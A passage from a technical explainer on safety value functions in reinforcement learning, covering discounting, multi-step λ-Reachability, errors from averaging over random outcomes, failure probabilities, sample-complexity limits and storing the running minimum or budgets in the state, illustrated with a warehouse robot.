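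The final discount factor still limits how far ahead the value can register a failure. With margins of 1 and −1, a final γ of 0.9999 gives a horizon of 6,931 steps, while 0.99 gives 68.

### Looking many steps ahead at once

With a one-step equation, information about a failure travels back only one step per update, and raising γ makes the updates more accurate but weakens the contraction. *λ-Reachability* (2026) addresses both problems by looking a random number of steps ahead. It estimates the safety value of a fixed policy instead of searching for the best one. With the signs reversed, its equation is

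V(xₜ) = the average of min{ l(xₜ), l(xₜ₊₁), …, l(xₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }

Here n is a random whole number with an average of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is between 0 and 1. The last term, b, is the estimated value V(xₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number too high to affect the minimum. With λ = 0.99, the program looks 100 steps ahead on average and takes the worst margin observed over those steps.

If λ is 0, n is always 1, and averaging over the two possibilities for b gives exactly the equation of Fisac and colleagues with δ in place of γ. For larger λ, the update shrinks differences by the average of δⁿ, which works out as

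(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With λ and δ both at 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, so each update roughly halves the largest difference between two guesses. The one-step equation with γ = 0.99 shrinks that difference by only 1 per cent. *λ-Reachability* proves that its solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed below 1, so accuracy no longer requires a weak contraction.

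In the worked example, with both parameters at 0.99, a doomed state looks safe only when the failure is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 for the one-step equation with γ = 0.99. Raising λ to 0.999 increases this distance to about 800 steps and reduces the contraction factor to about 0.09. The error still leans towards calling states safe, because the program sometimes stops before it reaches the failure.

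However, the two controls are fully separate only in the limit. If λ stays at 0.99 and δ falls to 0.9, the contraction becomes stronger, but doomed states look safe when failure is 79 or more steps away, instead of 167 or more. The same effect appeared in the paper's experiments on flat ground, where the network labelled 0.2 per cent of the states before a failure as safe with δ at 0.99, 7.8 per cent at 0.9 and 17.5 per cent at 0.5.

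The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a policy already trained to walk. The researchers disturbed the robot so that it sometimes fell or was hit by a ball, and trained networks to predict the worst future margin. The one-step baseline used the equation of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. A third network learned directly from the worst margin in the rest of each recorded trajectory. It serves as an ideal for comparison because complete trajectories are often unavailable. The table shows how often each network labelled a state safe although a failure followed.

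| Test | One-step baseline | λ-Reachability | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

λ-Reachability also gave much earlier warnings. In simulation, it detected the coming failure for 98 to nearly 100 per cent of the time available before it happened, compared with about 22 per cent for the baseline.

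The longer horizon explains most of the gain in simulation. With λ = 0, a one-step horizon, the new method did almost as badly as the baseline and mislabelled 47.4 per cent of the states before a failure on flat ground. With λ = 0.5, an average horizon of two steps, it mislabelled 31.9 per cent. The simulated comparison used only 2,000 training steps, which left a one-step method little time to carry information back from distant failures, so more training might narrow the gap. A final γ of 0.99 also limits the baseline, however long it trains.

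For the tests on the real robot, the researchers trained for 10,000 steps but added several terms to λ-Reachability's training objective that the baseline did not have, including one that directly rewarded getting the sign right. With those terms and λ = 0, the error rates were 31.8 per cent for pushes and 54.0 per cent for thrown balls, already well below the baseline's. The added terms and the use of two networks instead of one probably account for part of the improvement, and the longer horizon for the rest.

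Looking further ahead did not always help on the real robot. When people pushed it, λ = 0.5 gave the earliest warnings and missed the fewest failures of any λ tested. The researchers suggest that noisy sensor readings made distant events hard to predict, whereas the thrown balls followed smooth paths that a motion-capture system tracked accurately. They recommend choosing λ so that the average number of steps matches the usual time to failure.

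## What happens when the next state is uncertain?

So far, the current state and action have determined the next state. But a real robot's wheels may slip, so the same action can lead to different states with different probabilities. Averaging over the possible next states, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, turns the safety equation into

V(x) = min{ l(x), the maximum over actions u of E[V(x′)] }

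where E stands for the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equation of this kind, with an opponent added, and a discounted version of it.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a margin of 1 and is about to hit a patch of oil. Whatever it does, there is an equal chance that it slides onto open floor, where its margin is 3 forever, or into the strip where people are working, where its margin is −1 forever. The average next value is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so

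V = min{1, 1} = 1

The sliding robot has the same value as a robot parked forever with a margin of 1, even though the sliding robot fails on half of its trajectories. Its worst margin is 1 on the trajectories where it stays safe and −1 on those where it fails, so its expected worst margin, the average over trajectories, is 0.

The lucky robot's worst margin is only 1, its margin at the start, so the higher margin on the open floor should not affect the value. In the averaged equation, that higher margin still offsets the failure. Taking the minimum was supposed to prevent a high margin at one moment from offsetting a failure at another, but averaging allows the same offsetting between possible futures. A higher margin can offset more failures. If the lucky outcome has a margin of 19, the value is still 1 when nine trajectories in ten fail.

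### Averaging before or after the minimum

For any fixed number l and any random number Y,

E[min{l, Y}] ≤ min{l, E[Y]}

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The smaller of l and Y is never above either one, so its average is at most l and at most E[Y], which gives E[min(l, Y)] ≤ min(l, E[Y]). The two sides are equal only if Y never falls on both sides of l. On the oil patch, l is 1 and Y is either 3 or −1, so the two sides differ.

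Applying the inequality at every step shows that the averaged equation, solved by the usual updates starting from the margin, gives at least the best expected worst margin and often more. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for the highest cost along a path, with the inequality reversed. They conclude that the expected highest cost of the current state can't be determined from the expected costs of the next states alone.

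A program that learns from samples often takes the minimum for each sample and then averages the results. Q-learning does this by moving its estimate towards min{l(x), V(x′)} for each next state it observes. On the oil patch this gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the right answer. But the estimate can still be wrong one step earlier. Suppose the robot has a margin of 0 just before it reaches the patch. The update there gives min{0, 0} = 0, although the worst margin from that point is 0 on half of the trajectories and −1 on the other half, an average of −0.5.

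*Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) contains this mistake. Gottipati and colleagues wanted a drug discovery program to find the single best molecule on a trajectory, so they maximised the highest reward instead of the sum. Their derivation moves an average inside the maximum as if this didn't change the result.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that the resulting value is only a lower bound on the expected highest reward and can pick the wrong policy. In its example, two policies both earn 6 on the first step. The first then earns 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the second earns 9 or 7. The expected highest reward is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the first policy and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the second. The recursive equation instead gives max{6, 6} = 6 for the first and max{6, 8} = 8 for the second, so it prefers the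 worse policy. The paper adds that the safety and reach-avoid methods of Fisac, Hsu and their colleagues apply only when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. A policy that picks its actions at random therefore causes the same problem, even in a deterministic environment.

The averaged value does still say something about the chance of failure. Suppose that no margin is above L and that every failure state has a margin of −m or lower. If the robot follows the equation, its average value never falls from one step to the next. The value is at most −m on failure and at most L otherwise, so if p is the probability of ever failing, V(x) ≤ −mp + L(1 − p). Rearranging gives

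p ≤ (L − V(x)) / (L + m)

On the oil patch, L is 3 and m is 1, so the bound is 2/4, which equals the chance of failing. But a value of 0 would guarantee only that p is at most 75 per cent. Zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones, and a safety filter that relied on the sign of the value would let the robot drive onto the oil.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Reading the discount factor γ as the chance that the episode continues brings an average into the equation even when the next state is certain. Suppose a robot's margins are 0, then 1, then −1 forever, and γ is 0.4. Working backwards through the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, the failure state has a value of −1, and the earlier values are

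Step 1: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × min{1, −1} = 0.2

Start: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × min{0, 0.2} = 0

If the episode actually stops at random, it ends at the start with probability 0.6, ends at step 1 with probability 0.24, and reaches the failure with probability 0.16. The worst margin is 0 in the first two cases and −1 in the third, so the expected worst margin is −0.16. The equation gives 0 instead because it lets the margin of 1 at step 1 offset the risk of failing later, even though the robot has already been at 0 and its worst margin can't rise above that.

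The discounted value equals the expected worst margin up to a random stop when the margin never rises along the trajectory, because there is then no later gain to cause the offsetting. For the robot with a margin of 1 for k steps and −1 afterwards, both are 1 − 2γᵏ.

### Planning for the worst outcome

One alternative is the adversarial equation, which treats chance as an opponent. On the oil patch it gives min{1, −1} = −1, even if the robot slides into the strip only once in a million times. Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. The method also needs a limit on the disturbance. If engineers model wind with a normal distribution, which gives even enormous gusts some probability, an unrestricted opponent could make almost every state unsafe.

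### The probability of failing

Another option is to give up the graded margin and compute how likely failure is. Let F(x) be the lowest probability of ever entering the failure set that any policy can achieve from x, and let c(x) be 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it. In the form that Ganai and colleagues use,

F(x) = max{ c(x), the minimum over u of E[F(x′)] }

Apart from the signs, this looks like the averaged safety equation, but here averaging introduces no error. If c(x) is 1, the maximum is 1 whatever happens later. If c(x) is 0, the maximum is the later probability, which cannot be negative. The possible next values therefore never fall on both sides of c(x), and the two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal. On the oil patch, F is 0.5. However, F doesn't measure how close the surviving trajectories come to failure.

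An approximate F can still give a guarantee if its error is in the right direction. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that this direction depends on the task. An engineer needs an overestimate of the probability of failure to guarantee a minimum probability of staying safe, and an underestimate of the probability of success for a reach-avoid problem.

The probability of staying safe for N steps can also be written as the average of a product. Let s(x) be 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it. The probability is then

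E[ s(x₀) × s(x₁) × … × s(x_N) ]

A single zero makes the whole product zero, and no later factor can change that. For a reach-avoid problem, let q(x) be 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. The probability of success is

E[ max over k ≤ N of s(x₀) × … × s(xₖ) × q(xₖ) ]

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms use a sum of rewards instead. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) prove in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* that a sum can reproduce this probability exactly. They add the remaining time to the state and make every state in the target or the failure set absorbing, so a robot that enters one stays there. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it is in the target when time runs out, and no other rewards.

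Each trajectory therefore earns a total reward of 1 if the robot reaches the target before failing and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of success. On the short route through the warehouse, the robot enters the strip at step 1 and stays there, so it never gets a reward for reaching the open floor beyond. Mitchell and colleagues used a similar idea in 2005 when they let the opponent freeze a system inside the failure set. Because the total never exceeds 1, it stays finite without discounting. For pure safety, only the failure states are absorbing, and a robot that is outside them when time runs out gets the reward.

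The time limit is important because without one, a careful policy and a careless one can both have a failure probability of 1. For example, a robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at every step has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but no chance of surviving forever.

Learning this probability with a neural network is still difficult. Hoshino and Nakahira found that a network trained only to satisfy the continuous-time equation could settle on an almost trivial solution, even though its error in the equation was small. They therefore train the network on simulated trajectories first and gradually give the equation more weight. This method recovered the right values on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution. They also applied it to a drifting car with eight state variables, including the remaining time, and the learned values were consistent with simulated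 runs.

### Discounted bounds on success

Without a time limit, researchers usually bring back a discount factor. For a fixed policy, let v(x) be 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set and γE[v(x′)] everywhere else. A trajectory that succeeds after T steps contributes γᵀ instead of 1, so v(x) never exceeds the probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to find policies that reach a target with a required probability at the lowest cost.

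The bound becomes weak when the target is far away. The table shows what it guarantees for a robot that always succeeds.

| Steps to the target | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The equation that Pan and colleagues use for learning has a graded target margin. With the signs reversed, it is

R(x) = min{ l(x), max{ g(x), γE[R(x′)] } }

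where l is M outside the failure set and −M inside it, and g is M in the target and negative elsewhere. They prove that if R(x) is positive, the policy succeeds with a probability of at least R(x)/M. This bound can be weaker than v(x), because each failure counts as −M and offsets a success. If the robot will either reach the target or fail on the next step, with equal probability, R is 0 and guarantees nothing, while v is γ/2.

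The advantage is in training, because g can rise as the robot approaches the target, guiding it before its first success. With noise added to the actions, a simulated hopping robot reached its target in 94 per cent of runs with this equation and in 32 per cent with the simpler one. For a simulated running robot, the figures were 80 and 44 per cent.

Pan and colleagues also correct for the number of steps taken. They estimate the average of γᵀ over successful trajectories and divide the bound v by it. If a robot succeeds half the time and needs 100 steps, v is about 0.18 with γ = 0.99. Dividing by 0.37 brings it back to about 0.5. But if the average is underestimated as 0.3, the result is 0.61, which is too high. They therefore use the corrected figure to guide training and don't present it as a guaranteed bound.

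### The expected worst margin

A designer who still wants a graded measure can optimise the expected worst margin itself. The equation then has to carry the running minimum m, the lowest margin met so far:

J(x, m) = the maximum over u of E[ J(x′, min{m, l(x′)}) ]

When time runs out, J equals m. On the oil patch, m starts at 1 and becomes 1 or −1, so J is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which is the correct value. J now takes the minimum along each trajectory before averaging, so high margins later on cannot offset a failure. The best action may depend on m as well as on x. Zhang et al. and Veviurko et al. use equations of this kind for highest costs and highest rewards.

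Zhang and colleagues found that a robot minimizing its maximum cost may never reach its target. Once it has met a cost of 30, further steps that cost 30 or less do not raise its maximum, so it can circle forever to avoid a higher-cost step on the way to the target. They prevent this with a time limit and a large penalty for not arriving. In a grid world where each move could go astray, their robot had to cross one of two cells, with costs of 30 and 90, and it chose the lower-cost cell.

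Even when computed correctly, the expected worst margin is a poor test of a hard constraint. The next table compares it with the other measures for a robot that starts with a margin of 1.

| What happens next | Averaged equation | Worst outcome | Chance of failing | Expected worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 3 (90%) or −1 (10%) | 1 | −1 | 10% | 0.8 |
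| 3 (50%) or −1 (50%) | 1 | −1 | 50% | 0 |
| 19 (10%) or −1 (90%) | 1 | −1 | 90% | −0.8 |

The averaged equation ranks every gamble above certain safety, even the one that fails nine times in ten. The expected worst margin ranks the last two gambles below certain safety, but it still ranks a 10 per cent chance of failure above a certain safe margin of 0.5. Taking the minimum over time stops good margins from offsetting a failure within the same trajectory, but taking the expectation still lets safe trajectories offset ones that fail.

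Ganai and colleagues object to the expected worst cost for a different reason. In their survey, every safe state has a cost of zero, so nothing can offset a failure, and the expected worst cost is zero only if the probability of failure is zero. A policy that acts partly at random has some chance of failing from most states, so almost no state would have an expected worst cost of zero. This makes the measure useless for finding the states where a hard constraint can be met. They recommend using the probability of failure instead. They also describe the ordinary recursive equation as returning the expected worst cost when chance is involved, but by Jensen's inequality the equation generally returns a lower value.

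### Limits on learning from samples

Using any of these measures requires the probability of each next state, or at least the set of possible next states. Without a model, this information must be learned from samples. In 2021, two groups independently proved that no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees a nearly optimal policy when the policy must never fail.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to sensitivity to small changes in transition probabilities. In an example similar to theirs, a robot on a ledge can hold on or jump. If holding on is perfectly safe and jumping always ends in failure, the best policy is to hold on forever. But if the robot slips with probability 0.001 at each step it holds on, and a jump takes it to permanent safety with probability 0.001, then holding on forever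 guarantees a slip, so jumping is best. An engineer whose estimates are off by 0.001 may therefore get a policy that jumps from a ledge where holding on was perfectly safe. Making the error smaller doesn't help unless it is exactly zero, because any fixed positive chance of slipping at each step makes a slip certain over unlimited time.

Discounted sums do not have this sensitivity. Suppose a failure has a penalty of 1, discounted with γ = 0.99. If the robot holds on, a slipping probability of 0.001 at each step gives an expected penalty of about 0.09, and a probability of 0.0001 gives about 0.01. The expected penalty approaches zero as the estimated probability does. Without discounting, the expected penalty is 1 for any positive probability.

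*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The paper uses the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires the program to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

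Their counterexample has two possible environments. In one, action A moves the robot to a permanently safe state with a small probability p, and action B moves it to a failure state with the same probability. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The robot can tell which environment it is in only after one of these rare moves, and its chance of seeing one in N tries is at most

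1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an action fails with probability p equal to one in a billion, a million tries have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure. Otherwise, the program can only guess which action is safe. If it guesses wrong and repeats that action forever, it is certain to fail eventually, while the right action never fails. For any number of samples a designer chooses, some p is small enough that the samples will probably include no failure.

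With a time limit of 1,000 steps, such rare moves hardly matter, because the wrong action would cause a failure only about once in a million runs. Yang and colleagues prove that a program can get the guarantee exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory has met the requirement. This is true of "never fail in the next 1,000 steps" but not of "never fail".

It also helps to know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.1 per cent, about 3,000 tries of an action in a state will reveal any particular possible transition with 95 per cent confidence. In a deterministic system, a single try shows where an action leads. The theorems also don't rule out a program that eventually converges to the right policy but has no way to detect when it has done so.

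Discounting restores the guarantee but changes the task. Alur and colleagues describe methods that turn requirements like these into discounted rewards. These methods find the right policy if γ is high enough, but the required value depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. On the ledge with a slipping probability of 0.001, a robot that minimises the discounted cost will keep holding on, and so eventually fall, unless γ is above about 0.999999. If the probability is 0.0001, γ has to be above about 0.99999999.

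## Does the value function remember past failures?

On the short route through the warehouse, the robot drives through the strip at step 1 and reaches open floor at step 2. Its safety value there is 4, the same as if it had never entered the strip. But the worst margin of the whole trajectory is −1, and nothing the robot does later can raise it. The table shows both numbers and the running minimum m, the lowest margin the robot has had so far.

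| Short route | Margin | Running minimum m | Safety value V | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Step 3 onward | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |

A failure permanently affects the score of a whole trajectory, but the value of a state depends only on the present and future. The same is true in reach-avoid problems. Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that if a system enters the failure set before the target, its score counts as a failure at every later time, because the score includes every margin since the start. Yet the reach-avoid value at step 2 of the short route is 1, which means success.

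A safety filter needs only V, because no action can change the past. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot has ever driven into the strip needs m or a log. A past failure affects V only through its effect on the current state. For example, a collision might bend one of the robot's wheels. The wheel's condition is part of the state, so V is lower if the robot can no longer steer well.

### Why pure safety needs no memory

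Suppose the next state is certain, and let w be the worst margin from now on. The final score of the trajectory is

min{m, w}

Raising w never lowers this number. A policy that achieves the highest possible w therefore achieves the highest possible final score, whatever m is. That highest w is V(x), and a robot achieves it by always moving to the next state with the highest V, which requires only the current state. The same holds when an opponent chooses the disturbance, since the controller still does best by guaranteeing the highest w. (A robot that has to work out its state from noisy sensors may need memory for that, but this is a separate problem.)

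*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for systems with finitely many states and actions. A single policy that depends only on the current state does as well as the best sequence of actions from every starting state, even though those sequences could be chosen using any information about the past.

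They prove the same for reach-avoid problems, where a robot that breaks ties arbitrarily can wait forever. Their proof settles the states one group at a time, from the highest value down. Each newly settled state either achieves its value immediately or gets an action that leads to a state already settled, so the robot cannot cycle between states.

### Ties after a failure

The formula min{m, w} also has a weakness. The lowest margin in the warehouse is −1, so once the robot has been in the strip, its final score is −1 whatever it does next, even if it drives back through the strip a hundred times. If another part of the building had a margin of −3, entering it would still lower the score, but returning to the strip would not.

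The policy derived from V does not have this problem. At step 2, staying on the open floor has a value of 4 and going back has a value of −1, so the robot stays. During training, a program that scores only whole trajectories gives the same score to a robot that stays clear of the strip after one failure and one that keeps returning, but a program that learns V at every state the robot visits, including those after a failure, gives these two choices different values.

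But V can also give two paths the same value before a failure. Suppose a robot's brakes fail on a ramp, and it will hit a wall in ten steps, with a margin of −1. Before then, it can either roll along an empty aisle or scrape past some shelves, with a margin of −0.5. V is −1 in both cases, so it gives a policy no basis for choosing the empty aisle.

### When chance makes the past matter

The no-memory argument relies on each policy leading to one known w. When outcomes are random, a policy can lead to several values of w, and m caps the good ones but leaves the bad ones unchanged.

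Suppose the robot is in a state where it can choose between a certain margin of 0 and a gamble. The gamble gives a margin of 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and nothing happens afterwards. The robot aims to maximise the expected worst margin over the whole trajectory.

| Running minimum m | Score of the sure option | Expected score of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
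| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | Gamble |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 | Sure option |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | No difference |

A robot whose margin has already fallen to 0 gains nothing from a later margin of 1, so the gamble can only hurt it. The best choice changes when m, the lowest margin so far, is 2/3. A policy that depends only on the current state must make the same choice for every m, so it is wrong for some values. The averaged equation does not contain m, so it cannot be right in every case either.

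*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. The first step gives the agent 1 or −1 with equal probability. On the second step, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the gamble is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0. After a −1, the sure option is better, because the gamble could lower the minimum to −2. An agent that takes the first step into account gets an average minimum of −0.15. An earlier method without memory, by Cui and Yu, always picks the sure option and averages −0.5. Memory explains only part of this difference, since an agent that always gambled would average −0.2.

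When outcomes are partly random, the past matters for some objectives but not for others. A robot that aims to minimise the probability of ever failing can ignore its past. If it has already failed, that probability is 1 whatever it does, and if it has not, it should minimise the probability of failing from now on, so the same policy is best in both cases. The past does matter for the expected worst margin, because that score depends on how low the margin has been, not just on whether it has been negative.

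### Rewards, targets and the past

If a robot must never fail and hasn't failed so far, it doesn't need to remember its past. It can choose the most rewarding policy among those that never fail. The past matters when the task allows a few failures, or when it also includes scoring robots that have already failed.

Suppose the robot earns 10 by going through the strip and 7 by going around it, and loses 5 at the end of the day if it has failed at any time. If it has not failed yet, it should go around, because 7 is more than 10 − 5. If it has already failed, it loses the 5 either way, so it should go through again. Here a perfect memory makes a second failure more likely, because the penalty applies only once.

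A limit on the number of failures has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left, which brings a reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the task. Its total damage must never exceed Δ units. The best policy is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot take past damage into account, so the only such policy that is certain to respect the limit always goes right, which earns the least reward.

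The past can also matter in a deterministic system if the robot has to reach a target and stay safe afterwards. Sharpless and colleagues score such a trajectory by the lower of its best target margin and its worst safety margin. In their example, a robot can cross a minor hazard, marked by a cone, to reach its target, or it can turn away. Suppose the target margin is 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere, and the safety margin is 0.2 at the cone and 1 elsewhere. From the same state, a robot that has not yet reached the target scores 0.2 by crossing and −1 by turning away, while a robot that started on the target scores 0.2 by crossing and 1 by turning away. The best action therefore depends on whether the robot has already reached the target, as well as on its current state.

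### Ways to store the past

In each of these cases, the remedy is to add a summary of the past to the state.

| What the system stores | Update when it moves to x′ | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Running minimum, m | m becomes min{m, l(x′)} | Maximising the expected worst margin |
| Failure flag | The flag becomes 1 if x′ is in the failure set, and otherwise keeps its value | Scores that depend on whether the system has ever failed |
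| Failure budget, K | K falls by 1 if the step causes damage | Tasks that allow a fixed number of failures |
| Nothing extra | The episode ends at the first failure, or the failure state becomes absorbing | Systems that do not continue after a failure |

The last option works because the current state then shows whether the system has failed. If failure were absorbing in the warehouse, the robot would remain in the strip from step 1, so its running minimum could never be −1 while its safety value was 4. Hoshino and Nakahira rely on this when they express the probability of success as a sum of rewards. However, a program trained this way gets no data on what happens after a failure, so it cannot learn how to recover.

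In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) note that a past-failure flag is necessary only if the controller may continue after a failure. They then show that capping the probability of failure can require another kind of memory, even when failure is absorbing. In a version of their example, a robot can wait or attempt a task, and its probability of failure is capped at 9 per cent. Each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of failure, and otherwise returns the robot to where it started.

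A robot that keeps attempting the task will eventually succeed or fail, and its probability of failure is 10 per cent however rarely it tries. Any memoryless policy that attempts the task at all therefore breaks the cap. The only memoryless policy that meets the cap waits forever and never succeeds. The robot could instead choose at random once, at the start. With probability 0.9 it attempts the task until it succeeds or fails, and otherwise it waits forever. It then fails 9 per cent of the time, which meets the cap, and succeeds 81 per cent of the time. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in the probability of success between policies with and without memory can be arbitrarily close to 1.

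The robot has to store the result of its own draw, which needs only one bit. In the general method, the robot begins with one policy and switches permanently to another at a random time. Omidi and colleagues tested this on a six-state system with the probability of failure capped at 15 per cent. Their method reached the target with a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.38 for a standard memoryless policy computed from the same solution.

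### Turning the minimum into a sum

Once the state includes a summary of the past, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the worst margin. Nägele and colleagues show how to do this for any score that depends on the sequence of rewards. At each step, the agent receives a new reward equal to the change in the score since the previous step. These new rewards add up to the final score, so maximising their sum also maximises the score.

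For the minimum over time, the first reward is the first margin. Every later reward is

min{0, l(x′) − m}

and m then becomes min{m, l(x′)}. The reward is zero unless the margin reaches a new low, in which case it equals the size of the drop, with a minus sign.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, margin | 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Short route, new reward | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
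| Long route, margin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Long route, new reward | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each route's new total equals its worst margin. No later reward is positive, so the open floor beyond the strip cannot make up for the failure. The objection to summing rewards therefore applies to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If rewards can also depend on the running minimum, a sum can express the same objective as the minimum.

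The method also works when outcomes are random. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score for every policy, so existing guarantees, such as those for Q-learning, still apply. Discounting is also more accurate in this form. If γ is the chance that the episode continues after each step, the discounted sum of the new rewards exactly equals the expected worst margin before the episode ends. For the robot with margins of 0, then 1, then −1 forever, and γ = 0.4, the new rewards are 0, 0 and −1. Their discounted sum is −0.16, the correct expected worst margin, whereas the discounted safety equation gives 0.

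Storing the running minimum corrects the averaging but does not lengthen the horizon, so a failure far in the future still has little effect on the discounted sum. If a system has a margin of 1 for k steps and −1 afterwards, the sum is 1 − 2γᵏ with or without the running minimum.

Nägele and colleagues tested the general method on several problems. The one closest to safety is a simulated moon lander that loses points for its highest speed during the descent. For the same task reward, agents penalized for their highest speed kept it lower than agents penalized for speed at every step. Another test scored share portfolios by their average return divided by its variability. Training on this exact score improved results for the training years (13.3 against 10.5) but made no significant difference on later years (0.51 against 0.53), which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

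### Budgets for cost and damage

In *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024), a robot has to reach a target without failing first, at the lowest total cost, for example in energy. The method adds two numbers to the state, a failure flag and a budget. The flag records whether the robot has ever failed, and the budget starts at some z and falls by the cost of each step. The robot succeeds if it reaches the target with no recorded failure and a budget of at least zero.

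With the flag, a robot that has failed can never again satisfy the conditions for success, so the reach-avoid problem becomes one of reaching a target. The minimum cost is the lowest starting budget, z, with which the robot can succeed. The program trains one policy for many budgets by drawing z at random at the start of each run. It then searches for the lowest z that is sufficient according to the learned value function.

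The method matched the success rates of existing methods in simulation and cut costs by up to 57 per cent. A pendulum that had to swing upright learned to build up momentum over several swings, which took longer but used less energy. A drone in a city first flew downwind instead of against the wind. The researchers also tried many combinations of weights for a standard method that adds rewards and penalties, and none did as well. These tests cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the flag contributes.

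So and colleagues acknowledge that two policies can tie if neither reaches the target, even if one is unsafe. This happens because the value keeps the best moment of the trajectory, so a robot that comes close to the target and then fails can score the same as one that comes equally close and stays safe. Their theory also assumes the next state is certain. Pan and colleagues later dropped that assumption for the same kind of task.

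Castellano and colleagues use a budget for the damage itself. K starts at Δ and falls by one with each unit of damage, and the task fails if K would drop below zero. They prove that K is the only information about the past that the agent needs. They also define the minimal budget k(x, u), the smallest K with which an agent that takes action u in state x can be certain of staying within its limit. It satisfies

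k(x, u) = the maximum over possible next states x′ of [ d + the minimum over u′ of k(x′, u′) ]

where d is 1 if the step to x′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take any action whose minimal budget is no higher than K. The equation depends on which next states are possible but not on how likely they are.

Like the undiscounted safety equation, this one has many solutions, because adding 1 to every minimal budget gives another solution. The right one is the smallest, and Castellano and colleagues prove that repeated updates find it if they start from zero everywhere.

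In the warehouse, the short route needs a budget of 1 and the long route needs 0. A robot with a budget of K = 1 may go through the strip once if the reward is high enough. This reduces K to 0, and after that the robot may take only actions that are certain to avoid further failures. The stored failure therefore restricts the robot's later actions, whereas under the one-off penalty a past failure removed the robot's reason to be careful.

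Budgets can also control the risk of very bad outcomes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, maximise the average total reward in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5 per cent. The best action depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, so they add to the state a budget that falls by the reward received at each step. The original state and this budget are enough to choose the best action.

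### Staying safe after reaching a target

An ordinary reach-avoid value does not count failures after arrival. Sharpless and colleagues use a score that includes the worst safety margin over the whole trajectory. With this score, a policy needs memory, as the cone example shows. They store the best target margin so far and the lowest safety margin so far, and prove that for deterministic systems no further information about the past can improve the result.

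The value function itself can do without these two numbers. Sharpless and colleagues first compute the ordinary safety value V. They then replace the target margin g(x) with

min{ g(x), V(x) }

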